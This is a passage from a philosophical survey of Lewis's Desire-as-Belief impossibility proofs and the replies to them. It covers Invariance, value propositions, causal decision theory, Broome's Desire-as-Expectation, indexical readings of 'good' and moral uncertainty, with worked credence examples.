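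Exempting anything the agent is already certain of, though a natural repair, isn't enough. Suppose the woman learns only that she will get both the money and the lunch or neither. She still isn't certain that she will get either, but news of one would now be news of both, so they are equally desirable to her even though the money is still better. Or suppose she learns that she will get exactly one of them, although getting one wouldn't prevent her from getting the other. Hearing that she will have lunch would then be bad news, because she could infer that the money isn't coming, even though the lunch would be as good as before. A proposition's desirability in Jeffrey's sense depends on everything its truth would indicate, so how good the lunch is doesn't by itself determine how desirable it is.

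Russell and Hawthorne also restate their arguments without numerical credences, using only states of mind and a rule for updating them. Replacing conditionalization with another rule therefore avoids these arguments only if the order or repetition of updates matters under the new rule. Jeffrey conditionalization may be such a rule, since on one natural description the order of experiences can affect the final credences. But it doesn't easily avoid the arguments, because their principles concern updating on a proposition outright.

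The same style of argument also causes problems for claims that aren't about value. In 1976 Lewis refuted the claim that the credence in "if A, then B" always equals the credence in B given A. In Russell and Hawthorne's simplified version, the claim would make a conditional imply its second half, so you could conclude that Andrew is happy just from learning "if Andrew is at the talk, he is happy". They extend the argument to the word "probably". If one supposes that A is probable, it seems one should be more confident that A is true than that it is false. But someone who has learned that A is false stays certain of this whatever else she supposes, so she must also rule out that A is probable. This means that "probably A" implies A, which is absurd.

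These parallels make the result less distinctive as support for Hume. Most people accept that a person can believe "probably A", yet the same reasoning makes that look impossible. The common difficulty seems to lie in requiring a single proposition, with a fixed content, to match an attitude that changes with the evidence, as both desire and confidence do.

### What remains possible

Bradley and List describe Lewis's result as an inconsistency among three claims: that a person's desire for A is always given by her belief that A is desirable, that learning A never changes her desire for A, and that A and its desirability are sometimes correlated in her credences. Lewis rejected the first claim and kept the other two. His proofs therefore show that if an agent conditionalizes and keeps her basic values, her desire for A cannot always equal her credence in one fixed proposition about A's goodness.

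Hájek and Pettit quote Oddie's view that the 1988 argument, if sound, comes as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value, the view that there are facts about what is good. They have good reason to disagree with him, as they do, because no step in the proofs depends on whether such facts exist.

The proofs also do not show that desires are unaffected by beliefs, even beliefs about what is worth doing. Suppose that the servant with the sealed letter assigns a world value 1 if he carries out the task in the letter and 0 if he doesn't. Every clue about the letter can change which tasks he wants to do, and he can conditionalize on every clue without contradiction. The desirability of doing a task is his credence that he will have done what the letter says, given that he does that task. In the first table, A can stand for the proposition that he does a particular task, and G(A)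 for the proposition that the letter specifies it. After he learns "A or G(A)", his credence that the letter specifies the task rises to 0.75, while the desirability of doing it stays at 0.6. He violates Desire-as-Belief without being confused, and his beliefs about the letter still govern his desires.

According to the strong opponent of Hume, everybody is like this servant, but with objective goodness in place of the letter. In Campbell's account, the strong view is that V(A) = P(G given A) for every rational agent, where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. This is Jeffrey's formula with a basic value of 1 for every world in which G is true and 0 for every other world, so the equation still holds after the agent learns something new. Lewis called the strong view a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of the opposition to Hume and did not try to refute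 it. Campbell guesses that Lewis, as a committed Humean, saw no real chance that reason requires everyone to want the same things.

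## Does the impossibility proof rest on a premise that can be given up?

Desire-as-Belief leads to a contradiction only in combination with four other assumptions. The first, Invariance, is that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. The second is that every proposition A has its own fixed value proposition G(A), and that the two can be true or false in any combination. The third is that desirability is Jeffrey's news value. The fourth is that a rational agent can learn any proposition she has not ruled out, and that she conditionalizes when she does. Critics have rejected each of these assumptions, but rejecting one usually means accepting something else that is hard to believe.

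### Invariance

On the fixed scale, Invariance follows from conditionalization and constant basic values. An opponent of Hume might ask why basic values should be constant, since someone who changes her mind about what is good seems to have a reason to value whole worlds differently. Lewis answered in 1988 that a fully specific world includes a hypothesis about what is good. He imagined a world in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. The suffering would be good in that world, so Lewis valued the world highly. He gave it almost no credence because he believed that pain is no good, but that belief did not lower the value he assigned to it.

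In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this defence requires propositions that specify whether their own truth would be good. Suppose a person is in pain in some world. For the value of that fact to stay fixed, the world must also settle whether pain is good. But then it contains a further fact, that pain is good or that it isn't, whose value must stay fixed too. So the world must also settle whether it is good that pain is good, and so on. The series ends only with a proposition that describes everything, including whether its own truth would be good. Bradley and Stefánsson see no reason for Hume's opponents to believe in such propositions. Someone can think that rain tomorrow would be good without thinking that there is a fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

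The reply weakens Lewis's reason for Invariance, but basic values could still be constant for some other reason. Bradley and List give an example meant to show that they are not. Suppose an athlete cares only about being a good athlete. She is 80% confident that she will do well in the high jump and badly in the 100 metres, rather than the other way round, and she doesn't know which event counts for more. If a world is worth 1 when she does well in the event that counts for more and 0 when she doesn't, the high jump counting for more has a desirability of 0.8, and she hopes that it does. Then she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres instead. The desirability of the high jump counting for more falls to 0, and she now hopes that the 100 metres counts for more.

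Bradley and List conclude that her evaluations of worlds depend on her beliefs about her performance. But a fully specific world includes both her results and the standard for judging them, and the value of each world is the same before and after the news. Only her desire for a particular standard has changed. This is consistent with Invariance, because she learned a fact about her results.

Bradley and Stefánsson also object that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's convention of giving the tautology T a constant desirability. They think the convention is natural on several readings of desirability. For example, if we measure a person's desire for something by what she would give up to get it, she should give up nothing for what she already has. The conflict is awkward for decision theorists generally, since *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* points out that both Jeffrey and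 Joyce accept a thesis that implies Invariance.

The earlier discussion of the two scales treated this as a choice about where to put the zero point. For someone who believes Desire-as-Belief, however, the choice has consequences. Let t be the constant desirability of the tautology. After the agent learns A, she is certain of it, so A is exactly as desirable as T:

V_A(A) = V_A(T) = t.

Desire-as-Belief still applies to her, so her credence that A is good must equal this desirability. By conditionalization,

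P(G(A) given A) = P_A(G(A)) = V_A(A) = t.

This holds for every A that she could learn. If t is 0.5, then on learning that the department has hired Meane, she must be exactly 50% confident that hiring him was good. She would have to be just as confident that the outcome was good if she learned instead that the department had hired Neiss, that a friend had survived an operation, or that the friend had died in it.

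Most values of t are impossible anyway. The thesis applies to the tautology too, so it requires P(G(T)) = V(T) = t at all times. If t lies strictly between 0 and 1, the agent is unsure whether G(T) is true, so she could learn that it is. Her credence in it would then rise to 1 while V(T) stayed at t, which the thesis rules out. So t must be either 0 or 1. But V(T) is the average value of all the worlds she considers possible, and on this thesis each of them has a value from 0 to 1. Their average can be 0 or 1 only if every world has that same value. She is then indifferent to how things turn out, which is also the conclusion of the proof with Invariance. A defender could avoid restricting t to 0 or 1 by denying that anyone can learn a proposition like G(T), but whatever the agent heard had happened, she would still have to be equally confident that it was good.

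Bradley and Stefánsson think that people who believe in objective goodness can accept changing desirabilities. In their view the numbers only represent a ranking of worlds, much as degrees represent how warm things are, and the ranking stays the same when the numbers change. They are right about desirabilities alone, but Desire-as-Belief equates desirabilities with credences, and nobody can reset the zero point of a credence in a fixed proposition. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this problem by letting the content of value propositions change as the agent learns, which means giving up a different assumption.

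Dropping Invariance also does not help with the weaker principles that Russell and Hawthorne tested, such as the principle that an agent who learns that A is better than B must then desire A more. Their arguments rely on the fact that an agent who is certain of A gives it the same desirability as the tautology. This is true on both scales, because moving the zero point changes both desirabilities by the same amount.

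### Value propositions

Bradley and List keep Invariance and restrict the propositions to which Desire-as-Belief applies. In their model, a possible world is a pair made up of a factual state, which covers all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which covers all the facts about what is good. A proposition is purely factual if it rules out no evaluative state, and purely evaluative if it rules out no factual state. The agent's credence in each world is the product of her credences in its two parts:

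P(factual state and evaluative state) = P(factual state) × P(evaluative state).

The starting credences in the hiring example already have this form. The agent's credence that the department would hire Meane was 0.5, her credence that hiring him would be good was 0.6, and her credence in both was their product, 0.3. If purely factual news then raises her credence that the department will hire him to 0.9, her credence that hiring him would be good stays at 0.6, both overall and given that it hires him. Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can therefore both hold for purely factual propositions, however much factual evidence she receives. The friend's remark, "A or G(A)", caused trouble because it is partly about what happens and partly about what is good.

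Some philosophers would say that the physical facts determine what is good, so some combinations of factual and evaluative states are impossible. Bradley and List answer that an agent who doesn't know the correct moral theory can reasonably consider many evaluative states possible for the same facts. They claim only that the thesis is consistent when facts and values can be separated in this way, not that such separation is always possible.

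However, if facts and values are independent, factual evidence can never change the agent's beliefs about value. A trusted friend's praise for the appointment, for example, is a fact about what he said. On this model, learning that he praised it cannot make the agent more confident that the appointment would be good, so nobody could learn about goodness from anyone else.

The model also fits ordinary desires poorly. On a scale with 1 for a cure and 0 for harm, the desirability of the drug fell from 0.8 to 0.3 when the patient's blood test came back positive. If "taking the drug would be good" is purely evaluative, this purely factual result can't change her credence in it, and so, by Desire-as-Belief, can't change her desire for the drug. Bradley and List suggest that the least objectionable version of Desire-as-Belief applies only to complete factual states. The patient can then work out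 her desire for the drug with Jeffrey's formula, using her beliefs about how good each complete state would be.

This version is consistent, but it closely resembles the strong view that Lewis left alone, V(A) = P(G given A). If facts and values are independent, averaging over the complete states in which A is true gives the agent's credence, given A, that the actual state is good. This version also makes the link between belief and desire less direct than Hume's opponents might have hoped. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, says of a similar restriction that it is natural to want more, such as an account of how believing that giving this money to charity would be good motivates someone to give it.

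Where facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List would give up Invariance instead. They argue that if A is evidence about whether A is good, we should expect an agent's evaluation of A to change when she learns A. Her credence in G(A) does change, but A's desirability, in Jeffrey's sense, already reflects that evidence. After the friend's remark, for example, learning of the appointment would lower the agent's credence that it was good from 0.75 to 0.6, but its desirability was already 0.6.

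Campbell accepts Invariance and attacks the assumption that A and G(A) are logically independent, which he thinks is false by Lewis's own principles. Let H be the proposition that something good obtains. Campbell takes it to be trivially true that it would be good if something good obtained, and trivially false that it would be good if nothing good did. By Desire-as-Belief, then, V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. Since the desirability of the tautology is an average,

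V(T) = 1 × P(H) + 0 × P(not-H) = P(H).

After the agent learns A, the same reasoning gives V_A(T) = P(H given A). But V_A(T) = V_A(A), because she is now certain of A, and V_A(A) = V(A) by Invariance. So V(A) = P(H given A), and one more use of Desire-as-Belief gives

P(G(A)) = P(H given A).

The agent's credence that hiring Meane would be good must therefore always equal her credence that something good obtains *given* that the department hires him. This credence is already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating A and G(A) as separate propositions whose probabilistic relation could change with new evidence.

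The conclusion requires a fixed proposition whose credence always equals a conditional credence, and Lewis argued in 1976 that no such proposition exists except in trivial cases. Campbell admits that Lewis could reply this way, but answers that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave and that the 1976 result is controversial.

But the problem is easy to reproduce here. Suppose the agent gives some credence to the possibility that the department hires Meane and nothing good obtains. Then she learns not-H, that nothing good obtains. Her credence in H given A is now 0, so she must be certain that hiring Meane would not have been good. If the department turned him down and everything went badly, she could not think that it had missed a good appointment. If Desire-as-Belief implies this, Campbell has found another reason to reject it.

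A critic also cannot combine Campbell's argument with Bradley and List's model. The argument requires evaluating H, which is itself a claim about goodness, but the model includes value propositions only about purely factual claims.

### Causal decision theory

Lewis was a causal decision theorist, who rated actions by their effects, but he stated Desire-as-Belief in terms of news value. Hájek and Pettit explain that he wanted to measure how desirable states of affairs are, rather than how choiceworthy it is to act in ways that might bring them about.

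The two measures diverge in Newcomb's problem. You can take just a closed box, or take it along with a second box that contains a smaller sum. A very reliable predictor put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so causal decision theorists recommend taking both. But Williams notes that if you woke up the next day having forgotten what you did, many people would say you should hope you took only the closed box. On Lewis's view, you desire to take one box but ought to take two.

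In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Byrne and Hájek argued that Hume's opponents could escape the proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory. According to Williams, they objected to separating desirability from choiceworthiness. It does seem odd that someone could want something all things considered, be fully able to bring it about, and yet be rational in bringing about the opposite. If U(A) is the choiceworthiness of A, the thesis becomes U(A) = P(G(A)). Lewis's proof then no longer works as it stands, because learning A can change U(A), as it did with the harmless drink that was popular among people with a gene for heart disease.

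(Byrne and Hájek also proved a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 result. They suggested two other ways out, which were that the refutation might apply only to extremely idealized agents, or that decision theory might be unable to express the opposition to Hume at all.)

Williams shows how to repair the proof for most versions of causal decision theory. They calculate choiceworthiness by the formula

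U(A) = Σ v(w) P^A(w),

where P^A(w) is the agent's credence in w on the supposition that A *were* true. This is different from her credence given that A *is* true. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. Instead of letting the agent learn A, Williams replaces her credences with P^A. Supposing A a second time makes no difference, so U(A) stays the same, and the thesis then requires

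P^A(G(A)) = P(G(A)).

Whether this leads to a contradiction depends on P^A, which causal decision theorists calculate in different ways. One method averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on what. An agent who is certain which hypothesis is true has nothing to average over, so her P^A is her credence given A, and Lewis's original proof applies. In the drink example, this could be an agent who already knows from a test whether she has the gene.

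Another method uses the objective chance of each outcome given A. If the agent knows the chances, the thesis requires the chance of G(A) to equal the chance of G(A) given A. Conditionalizing the chances on "A or G(A)" breaks this equality, as it did for credences. Williams has to assume that the resulting chances are possible ones.

The thesis does hold under a method called imaging, which Joyce advocates. Imaging moves each world's credence to the nearest world in which A is true. If G(A) means "if A were true, something good would happen", the required equality always holds, because once A is supposed, asking what would happen if A were true adds nothing. In the hiring example, imaging also counts the worlds in which the department turns Meane down, according to what would have happened if it had hired him. After the friend's remark, these worlds contribute 0.375 and the worlds in which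 it does hire him contribute another 0.375, so U(A) is 0.75, the same as the agent's credence that hiring him would be good.

Williams rejects imaging because it can give terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you a game. If you decline, you get one Smartie. If you play, he flips a fair coin many times and gives you two Smarties, unless every flip lands heads, in which case you go to hell. The chance of going to hell is tiny, but hell is bad enough that you should decline. But on the theories of counterfactuals that Lewis and Williams have defended, if nobody flips the coin, it is true that it wouldn't have landed heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight and recommends playing. Williams also mentions cases from Hawthorne in which these theories let someone be certain that something would happen even though its chance is only a third.

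One could blame the theories of counterfactuals instead, but Williams argues that making credences in counterfactuals conform to the chances leads to another impossibility proof like Lewis's. A defender of the causal thesis therefore needs credences in counterfactuals that sometimes depart from the chances, and must be willing to act on those credences when they do.

Even if Lewis's proof could be avoided, the simple form of Desire-as-Belief would still fail. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* describes a case in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Suppose you are 90% confident that saving Ann would be good, and you think saving both would be twice as desirable as saving her alone. Desire-as-Belief then requires a credence of 1.8 that saving both would be good, which is impossible. To keep that credence from exceeding 1, you could be at most 50% confident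 that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit would be one in six.

"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here because the thesis fixes both ends of the scale. It means you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither, where saving neither is certainly bad. The example works equally well against the causal version of the thesis and doesn't involve learning.

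### Other ways of learning

Williams thinks the weakest point in Lewis's proof is the assumption that a rational agent could learn any proposition she has not ruled out. He doubts that someone can receive purely factual information about A while her views about what is good stay the same. Some conditionalizations may not correspond to any way of learning. But a restriction on what can be learned would have to exclude the friend's remark about Meane, which looks like something a person could simply be told. Defenders of the restriction would also have to say how the agent should change her mind when she hears the remark.

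Williams credits Andrew McGonigal with a related suggestion. If an agent's belief that something is good stops motivating her in the required way, perhaps she no longer has the full concept of goodness, even though she still uses the word. On this view, she could conditionalize on the friend's remark and remain perfectly rational, but she would end up with a thinner concept of goodness. It would be surprising if a remark about one job candidate could change her concept in this way.

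One could also deny that "A is good" states a fact. Someone who thinks it expresses an attitude might also deny that it can be part of a compound claim such as "A or G(A)". This would block the proofs against Desire-as-Belief, which rely on such compounds. But Russell and Hawthorne's arguments against weaker principles never combine an evaluative claim with anything else. They assume only that the order and repetition of updates make no difference.

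This is unavoidable if learning works by eliminating possible worlds. Removing the worlds where A is false and then those where B is false leaves the same worlds as the opposite order, and removing them again changes nothing. Russell and Hawthorne conclude that keeping the weaker principles requires a different picture of learning, at least for evaluative claims. They find one in dynamic semantics, a theory of meaning that treats a sentence as an instruction for changing one's state of information. The order of instructions often matters, as when adding eggs to a cake mixture before baking it gives a different result from adding them afterward.

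On this theory, "it might rain" is an instruction to test whether you have ruled out rain. Your state stays the same if you haven't, but if you have, you end up in an absurd state with no possibilities left. You can therefore learn that it might rain and then that it won't, but not in the reverse order. You can also accept "it might rain, and it won't" once, but accepting it again leads to absurdity, because by then you have ruled out rain.

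"A is better than B" can also be a test, which an agent passes if A is currently more desirable to her than B. An agent who accepts that A is better than B therefore always desires A more, as the principle requires. Russell and Hawthorne give an example with three equally probable worlds, worth 5, 10 and 15. A is true only in the world worth 10, and B is true in the other two. A and B both have a desirability of 10, so the agent fails the test. If she first learns that the world worth 15 is not actual, the desirability of B falls to 5 and she passes. Updates on ordinary facts can still work in the standard way, so the patient can treat her blood test as she did before.

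Russell and Hawthorne do not claim that this model is realistic, and it gives strange results when the agent already knows what will happen. Once the woman in their earlier example learns that she will get both the million dollars and the lunch, the two are equally desirable to her. She therefore fails the test for "the money is better than the lunch" and has to reject it, although she could have accepted it before she heard the news.

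In the model, she also cannot learn from somebody else what is better. If a trusted friend tells her that A is better than B, she either passes the test and keeps her existing desires, or fails it and ends up in the absurd state. The friend can never lead her to want A more. Her desires determine which claims about goodness she can accept, whereas Hume's opponents thought that beliefs about goodness could shape a person's desires.

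## Can desire follow beliefs about goodness in a weaker way?

Desire-as-Belief has another problem, even if a critic can block Lewis's proof. If your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and you are nearly certain that saving either of them would be good, Desire-as-Belief does not let you find saving both twice as desirable as saving one.

A defender could deny that saving both is so much better. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* tests this reply with a credence of 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be. The second rescue would then add only 0.05, about an eighteenth of what the first was worth. But after pulling Ann out of the water, you would still risk a great deal for Bob. In special circumstances, the second rescue could be worth less (if Ann and Bob hated each other) or more (if you would feel guilty about having chosen between them). Desire-as-Belief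 is supposed to hold for every rational agent, however, and it is hard to see why it would be irrational to value the two rescues equally.

The difficulty arises because the thesis treats goodness as all or nothing. A credence measures how sure you are that a rescue would be good, but not how good it would be.

### Degrees of goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational agent desires A to the degree of A's expected goodness. This is Desire-as-Expectation. If G_i is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

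V(A) = Σ i × P(G_i given A).

The agent groups the worlds where A is true by how good they are, multiplies each degree of goodness by her credence, given A, that the actual world is that good, and adds the results.

Suppose you are 90% confident that each life saved adds 5 to the goodness of the world, counting from 0 if both friends drown. You give the other 10% to a bleak theory on which saving lives adds nothing. Then

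V(only Ann is saved) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

V(both are saved) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Your credence that the outcome is good to some positive degree is 0.9 in both cases, but the desirability doubles. If six friends were in the water, saving all of them would have a desirability of 27, and your credence that that outcome is good could still be 0.9.

The formula also handles the mystery box that probably contains socks but might contain a python. If the socks are worth 1, the python is worth −1,000 and the probability of a python is 0.01, the desirability of getting the box is 0.99 − 10, or −9.01, even though you are 99% confident that getting it would be good.

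In this thesis, degrees of goodness apply to whole worlds, not to separate propositions like "you get this box". Russell and Hawthorne's argument about the boxes containing ten and twenty dollars therefore doesn't apply to it, because a world in which you get both boxes has a single degree of goodness, perhaps 30.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Desire-as-Expectation follows from Jeffrey's theory and is therefore consistent with it. Jeffrey's formula averages the basic values of the worlds in which A is true. If G_i contains exactly the worlds whose basic value is i, Broome's formula computes the same average after grouping worlds of equal value. Similarly, a teacher gets the same class average by adding up every pupil's mark or by first counting how many pupils got each mark.

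The friend's remark about Meane made Desire-as-Belief fail, but Broome's formula still holds after it. The formula uses only the agent's credences *given* that the department hires Meane, and the remark left those unchanged.

But if the thesis is just Jeffrey's formula with the worlds sorted differently, it is unclear what Hume and his opponents could still disagree about. Broome answers that they disagree about what makes a world good. Humeans think people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and their opponents deny this. Both sides can accept Desire-as-Expectation, and in his view neither needs Desire-as-Belief. An opponent of Hume only has to claim that some desires result from beliefs alone, not that desires equal beliefs.

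This compatibility depends on the formula leaving open what determines which worlds belong to each G_i. If an agent's own basic values determine this, she satisfies the thesis whatever she cares about. But if the facts about goodness determine it, the thesis requires every rational agent to give each world a basic value equal to how good that world really is.

### Desire by Necessity

In his second paper, Lewis considered a thesis of this more demanding kind, which he called Desire by Necessity. On this view, a rational agent must have certain basic desires whatever she believes. The strong opposition to Hume, V(A) = P(G given A), is the version of this thesis with only two degrees of goodness.

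Lewis granted that Desire by Necessity is opposed to Hume, but denied that it is the right kind of opposition, and said very little about why. A likely reason is that a compulsory desire works like any other. Suppose an agent is bound to want good things to happen. She comes to believe that things would go well if the department hired Meane, so she wants it to hire him. Her belief gave her a way to get something she already wanted, just as the patient's belief about the marker gave her a way to avoid harm. Hume could accept all of this except the claim that reason forces the basic desire on her. The opponent in Lewis's papers made a stronger claim, that a belief about what is good could move someone without a separate desire.

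Bradley and Stefánsson are more generous to Hume's opponents. They say that opponents can hold that rational people's beliefs about the good determine their desires, which then move them to act. If all rational people share the same basic desires, two of them can want different things only if their beliefs differ. Whether this refutes Hume depends on what one takes him to deny.

Desire by Necessity would insulate a rational agent's ultimate values from learning more securely than Hume's own view does. A Humean can allow that a frightening diagnosis changes what someone basically cares about without making her irrational. Under Desire by Necessity, such a change would always be irrational. Anything she learned about right and wrong would be information about which world she was in. She would be like the servant with the sealed letter, except that the letter's contents could not have been different.

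Even this thesis faces an impossibility result. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, treats Lewis's thesis and Broome's as the same and proves that this shared thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Desire-as-Expectation is still consistent with Jeffrey's formula, because the two averages are equal when the sorting follows basic values. The conflict therefore depends on the added conditions, and a defender can try to give one of them up, as critics of Lewis's original proof rejected premises of that proof. But the result suggests that the thesis is safe mainly when it adds little to Jeffrey's formula.

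### Propositions that change their content

Bradley and Stefánsson face a different problem, because they reject Invariance and keep the desirability of the tautology at 0. After an agent learns A, the desirability of A also becomes 0. But the expected goodness of A should not change, because learning A doesn't change her credences conditional on A. Desire-as-Expectation would then hold before she learned A and fail afterwards.

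Suppose you are waiting on shore for news of Ann and Bob. Each survivor makes the world better by 4 points, and you set the zero point so that your expected value is 0. Then you hear that at least one of them is safe.

| Outcome | Credence before | Degree of goodness before | Credence after | Degree of goodness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither survives | 0.5 | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| Exactly one survives | 0.25 | +1 | 0.5 | −2 |
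| Both survive | 0.25 | +5 | 0.5 | +2 |

Before the news, the desirability of at least one of them surviving was 3, the average of 1 and 5. Afterwards it is 0, because you are certain that at least one survives. If "good to degree 1" and "good to degree 5" still applied to the same worlds, the expected goodness would still be 3, and the thesis would fail.

Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by sorting the worlds again after the news. The worlds with one survivor now belong to "good to degree −2" and those with two belong to "good to degree 2". These average 0, as the thesis requires. In their notation, G_i(V) is the set of worlds to which the agent's *current* desirabilities give the value i, and the revised thesis is

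V(A) = Σ i × P(G_i(V) given A).

Learning something changes the agent's credences, her desirabilities and the contents of the propositions about goodness. The revised thesis follows from Jeffrey's theory even when the tautology has desirability 0.

The drawback is that claims about goodness no longer have a fixed content. Before the news, "The world is good to degree 1" was true if exactly one friend survived. After the news, it is true in none of the three outcomes, and the outcome with one survivor has gone from good to bad. Bradley and Stefánsson again reply that the ranking of worlds stays the same, and in the example two survivors are always better than one by 4 points. This reply works for claims that one thing is *better* than another, but it is less comforting for someone who thinks there are facts about what is *good*, because the zero point, and so whether an outcome is good at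 all, depends on what you were expecting.

This drawback also seems avoidable. On the fixed scale that Schwarz prefers, the three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 8 throughout. The desirability of at least one friend surviving is 6 both before and after the news, and no proposition has to change its content.

Bradley and Stefánsson give an example that might seem to show otherwise. Someone thinks it would be very bad if the Liberal Democrats won the next British election, but thinks better of the party after hearing its leader set out its policies. Bradley and Stefánsson say that a Liberal Democrat victory has moved to a better region of the goodness scale, but also that she has become more confident that, if the party wins, one of the better worlds will be actual. That is enough to raise the probability-weighted average goodness of the worlds in which the party wins, without any world becoming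 better or worse.

They also try to revive a version of Desire-as-Belief that has many degrees of goodness:

V(A) = Σ i × P(A is good to degree i).

Unlike Broome's formula, this one uses plain credences in claims about A's goodness. Both formulas can hold only if they give the same expected goodness. The obvious explanation would be that the credence that A is good to degree i always equals the credence that the *world* is good to degree i given A. Broome warned against equating these credences, because doing so conflicts with Lewis's 1976 result about conditionals. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the result applies only to propositions with fixed content.

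They are right about this, but moving the zero point does not solve the underlying problem. The friend's remark created a gap of 0.15 between the agent's credence that hiring Meane would be good and the desirability of hiring him, and subtracting the same amount from both figures does not change that gap. It would close only if the content of "hiring Meane would be good" changed in a way that fits this particular piece of evidence.

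### "Good" as a word like "I"

Hájek and Pettit had already proposed a change of this kind, which reverses the order of two phrases in Desire-as-Belief. In Lewis's version, for every proposition A *there is* a proposition G(A) such that, *for every* rational combination of credences and desirabilities, V(A) = P(G(A)). In theirs, *for every* such combination and every A, *there is* a proposition G(A) that satisfies the equation, so G(A) can differ from one combination to another.

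They call their version indexical. An indexical is a word like "I" or "tomorrow", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. If "good" is indexical, the proposition an agent expresses with "hiring Meane would be good" can change when her state of mind does.

Lewis's proofs then fail because they keep G(A) the same while the agent's credences change. After the friend's remark, the agent's credence that the department will turn Meane down is 0.375, and in the old sense of "good", hiring him would have been good in all of those worlds. If the boundary of "good" moves so that hiring him counts as good in only 60% of those worlds, weighted by her credence, they contribute 0.225 instead of 0.375. Her total credence that hiring him would be good then falls from 0.75 to 0.6, which equals both the desirability of hiring him and her credence that it would be good given that the department hires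 him.

The equation still holds, but the result is odd. In her new sense of "good", she is only 60% confident that turning Meane down would mean passing up a good appointment, which is what her trusted friend told her. She still believes what he meant, but she can no longer express it in his words.

Lewis had raised a similar worry about conditionals. He asked how people could disagree about a conditional, or change their minds about one, if the meaning of "if" depended on the speaker's state of mind. Hájek and Pettit consider this objection to an indexical "good". When one person calls something good and another denies it, each would be reporting her own attitude, and both reports could be true. They answer that people may assume their minds work alike, so that a difference in attitude is a sign that somebody has formed an attitude badly. Two people would then still have something to argue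 about. The answer helps less with the friend's remark, where one person has to retain a piece of advice while what she means by "good" changes.

Lewis also thought this weaker claim was too easy to satisfy, since some proposition will nearly always have the right credence. If the agent desires the appointment to degree 0.6, the proposition that a fair wheel with ten numbers will stop on one of six chosen numbers has a matching credence, but nobody would think it means that the appointment is good.

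Hájek and Pettit reply that success still counts when it is easy, and that it isn't always easy. An agent whose credences take only a few values may have desires that match none of them. With four equally likely worlds, for example, every credence is a multiple of 0.25. If A is true in three of these worlds, and their values are 1, 0 and 0, then A's desirability is one third, and no proposition has that credence.

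Their better reply is that some theories of ethics independently specify how the meaning of a value word depends on the speaker. G. E. Moore described subjectivism, the view that "this is good" means "I approve of this". James Dreier has defended speaker relativism, the view that it means that something meets the relevant standards, which may be the speaker's own. More controversially, Hájek and Pettit argue that expressivists, who hold that calling something good expresses approval of it, are committed to nearly the same thing. They reason that people sincerely express approval only when they believe they approve.

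The word "right" may be indexical even if "good" isn't. Consequentialists hold that the right option is the one with the best expected results. Many calculate those expectations from the agent's own credences, since otherwise a doctor could act wrongly by following excellent evidence that happened to be misleading. "Taking the drug is right for me" would then be a claim about the patient's credences as well as about cures and harms, and its content would change when a blood test changed her credences. Hájek and Pettit think the same holds for people who reject consequentialism. Someone who thinks she must never harm anyone, whatever the consequences, still has to judge how likely each option is to cause harm, and someone who must keep her promises can keep only those she remembers.

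These theories allow the content of value claims to change, but they do not guarantee that it changes in the way the equation requires. After the blurred test strip, the patient's expected value for taking the drug fell from 6 to 1. If she knows her own mind, she was certain before and after the test that taking it had the highest expected value, so her credence that it was right stayed at 1. Her desire weakened, but the belief that should have matched it did not change. Hájek and Pettit claim only that the impossibility proofs do not refute the indexical thesis.

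They also concede much to Hume. Beliefs about what is rational, or about what one approves of, are partly beliefs about one's own state of mind. They suggest that Hume meant to separate desires from beliefs about things other than those desires, and that Lewis's results support him on that.

Russell and Hawthorne found another difficulty for principles that are relative to the agent's state. Suppose you are looking at either a genuine Rembrandt, worth 15, or an excellent forgery, worth 5. If it is genuine, you can tell, but if it is a forgery, you can't. It is in fact a forgery, so you consider both possibilities equally likely, and the desirability is 10.

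Now you learn that the desirability, *according to the state you were in*, was 10. It would have been 15 if the picture were a genuine Rembrandt, so you can infer that it is a forgery, and the desirability drops to 5. A principle on which you should desire something to degree 10 when you learn that its value for you was 10 therefore gives the wrong answer.

The argument applies only to agents who can be unsure of their own state of mind. An agent with perfect self-knowledge would escape it, but she would also learn nothing from being told what she values. Russell and Hawthorne also point out that relativized principles lose much of the original's appeal. It sounded obvious that someone who learns that A is good should want A, but it is much less obvious why learning how much she valued something a moment ago should determine how much she values it now.

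### Wanting things if a moral theory is true

An agent's beliefs about goodness could also guide her desires without matching them. Recent work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when you do not know which moral theory is correct, raises this possibility. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have defended Maximisation of Expected Choiceworthiness. Under this rule, you take the value that each moral theory assigns to an option, weight it by your credence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total.

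In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with her money. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory that assigns 1,000 to giving it to the Malaria Consortium, a charity, and 10 to giving it to her family. She has credence 0.6 in a theory that puts family first, assigning 40 to the charity and 60 to her family. The charity scores 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424 and her family scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40, so she should give the money to the charity.

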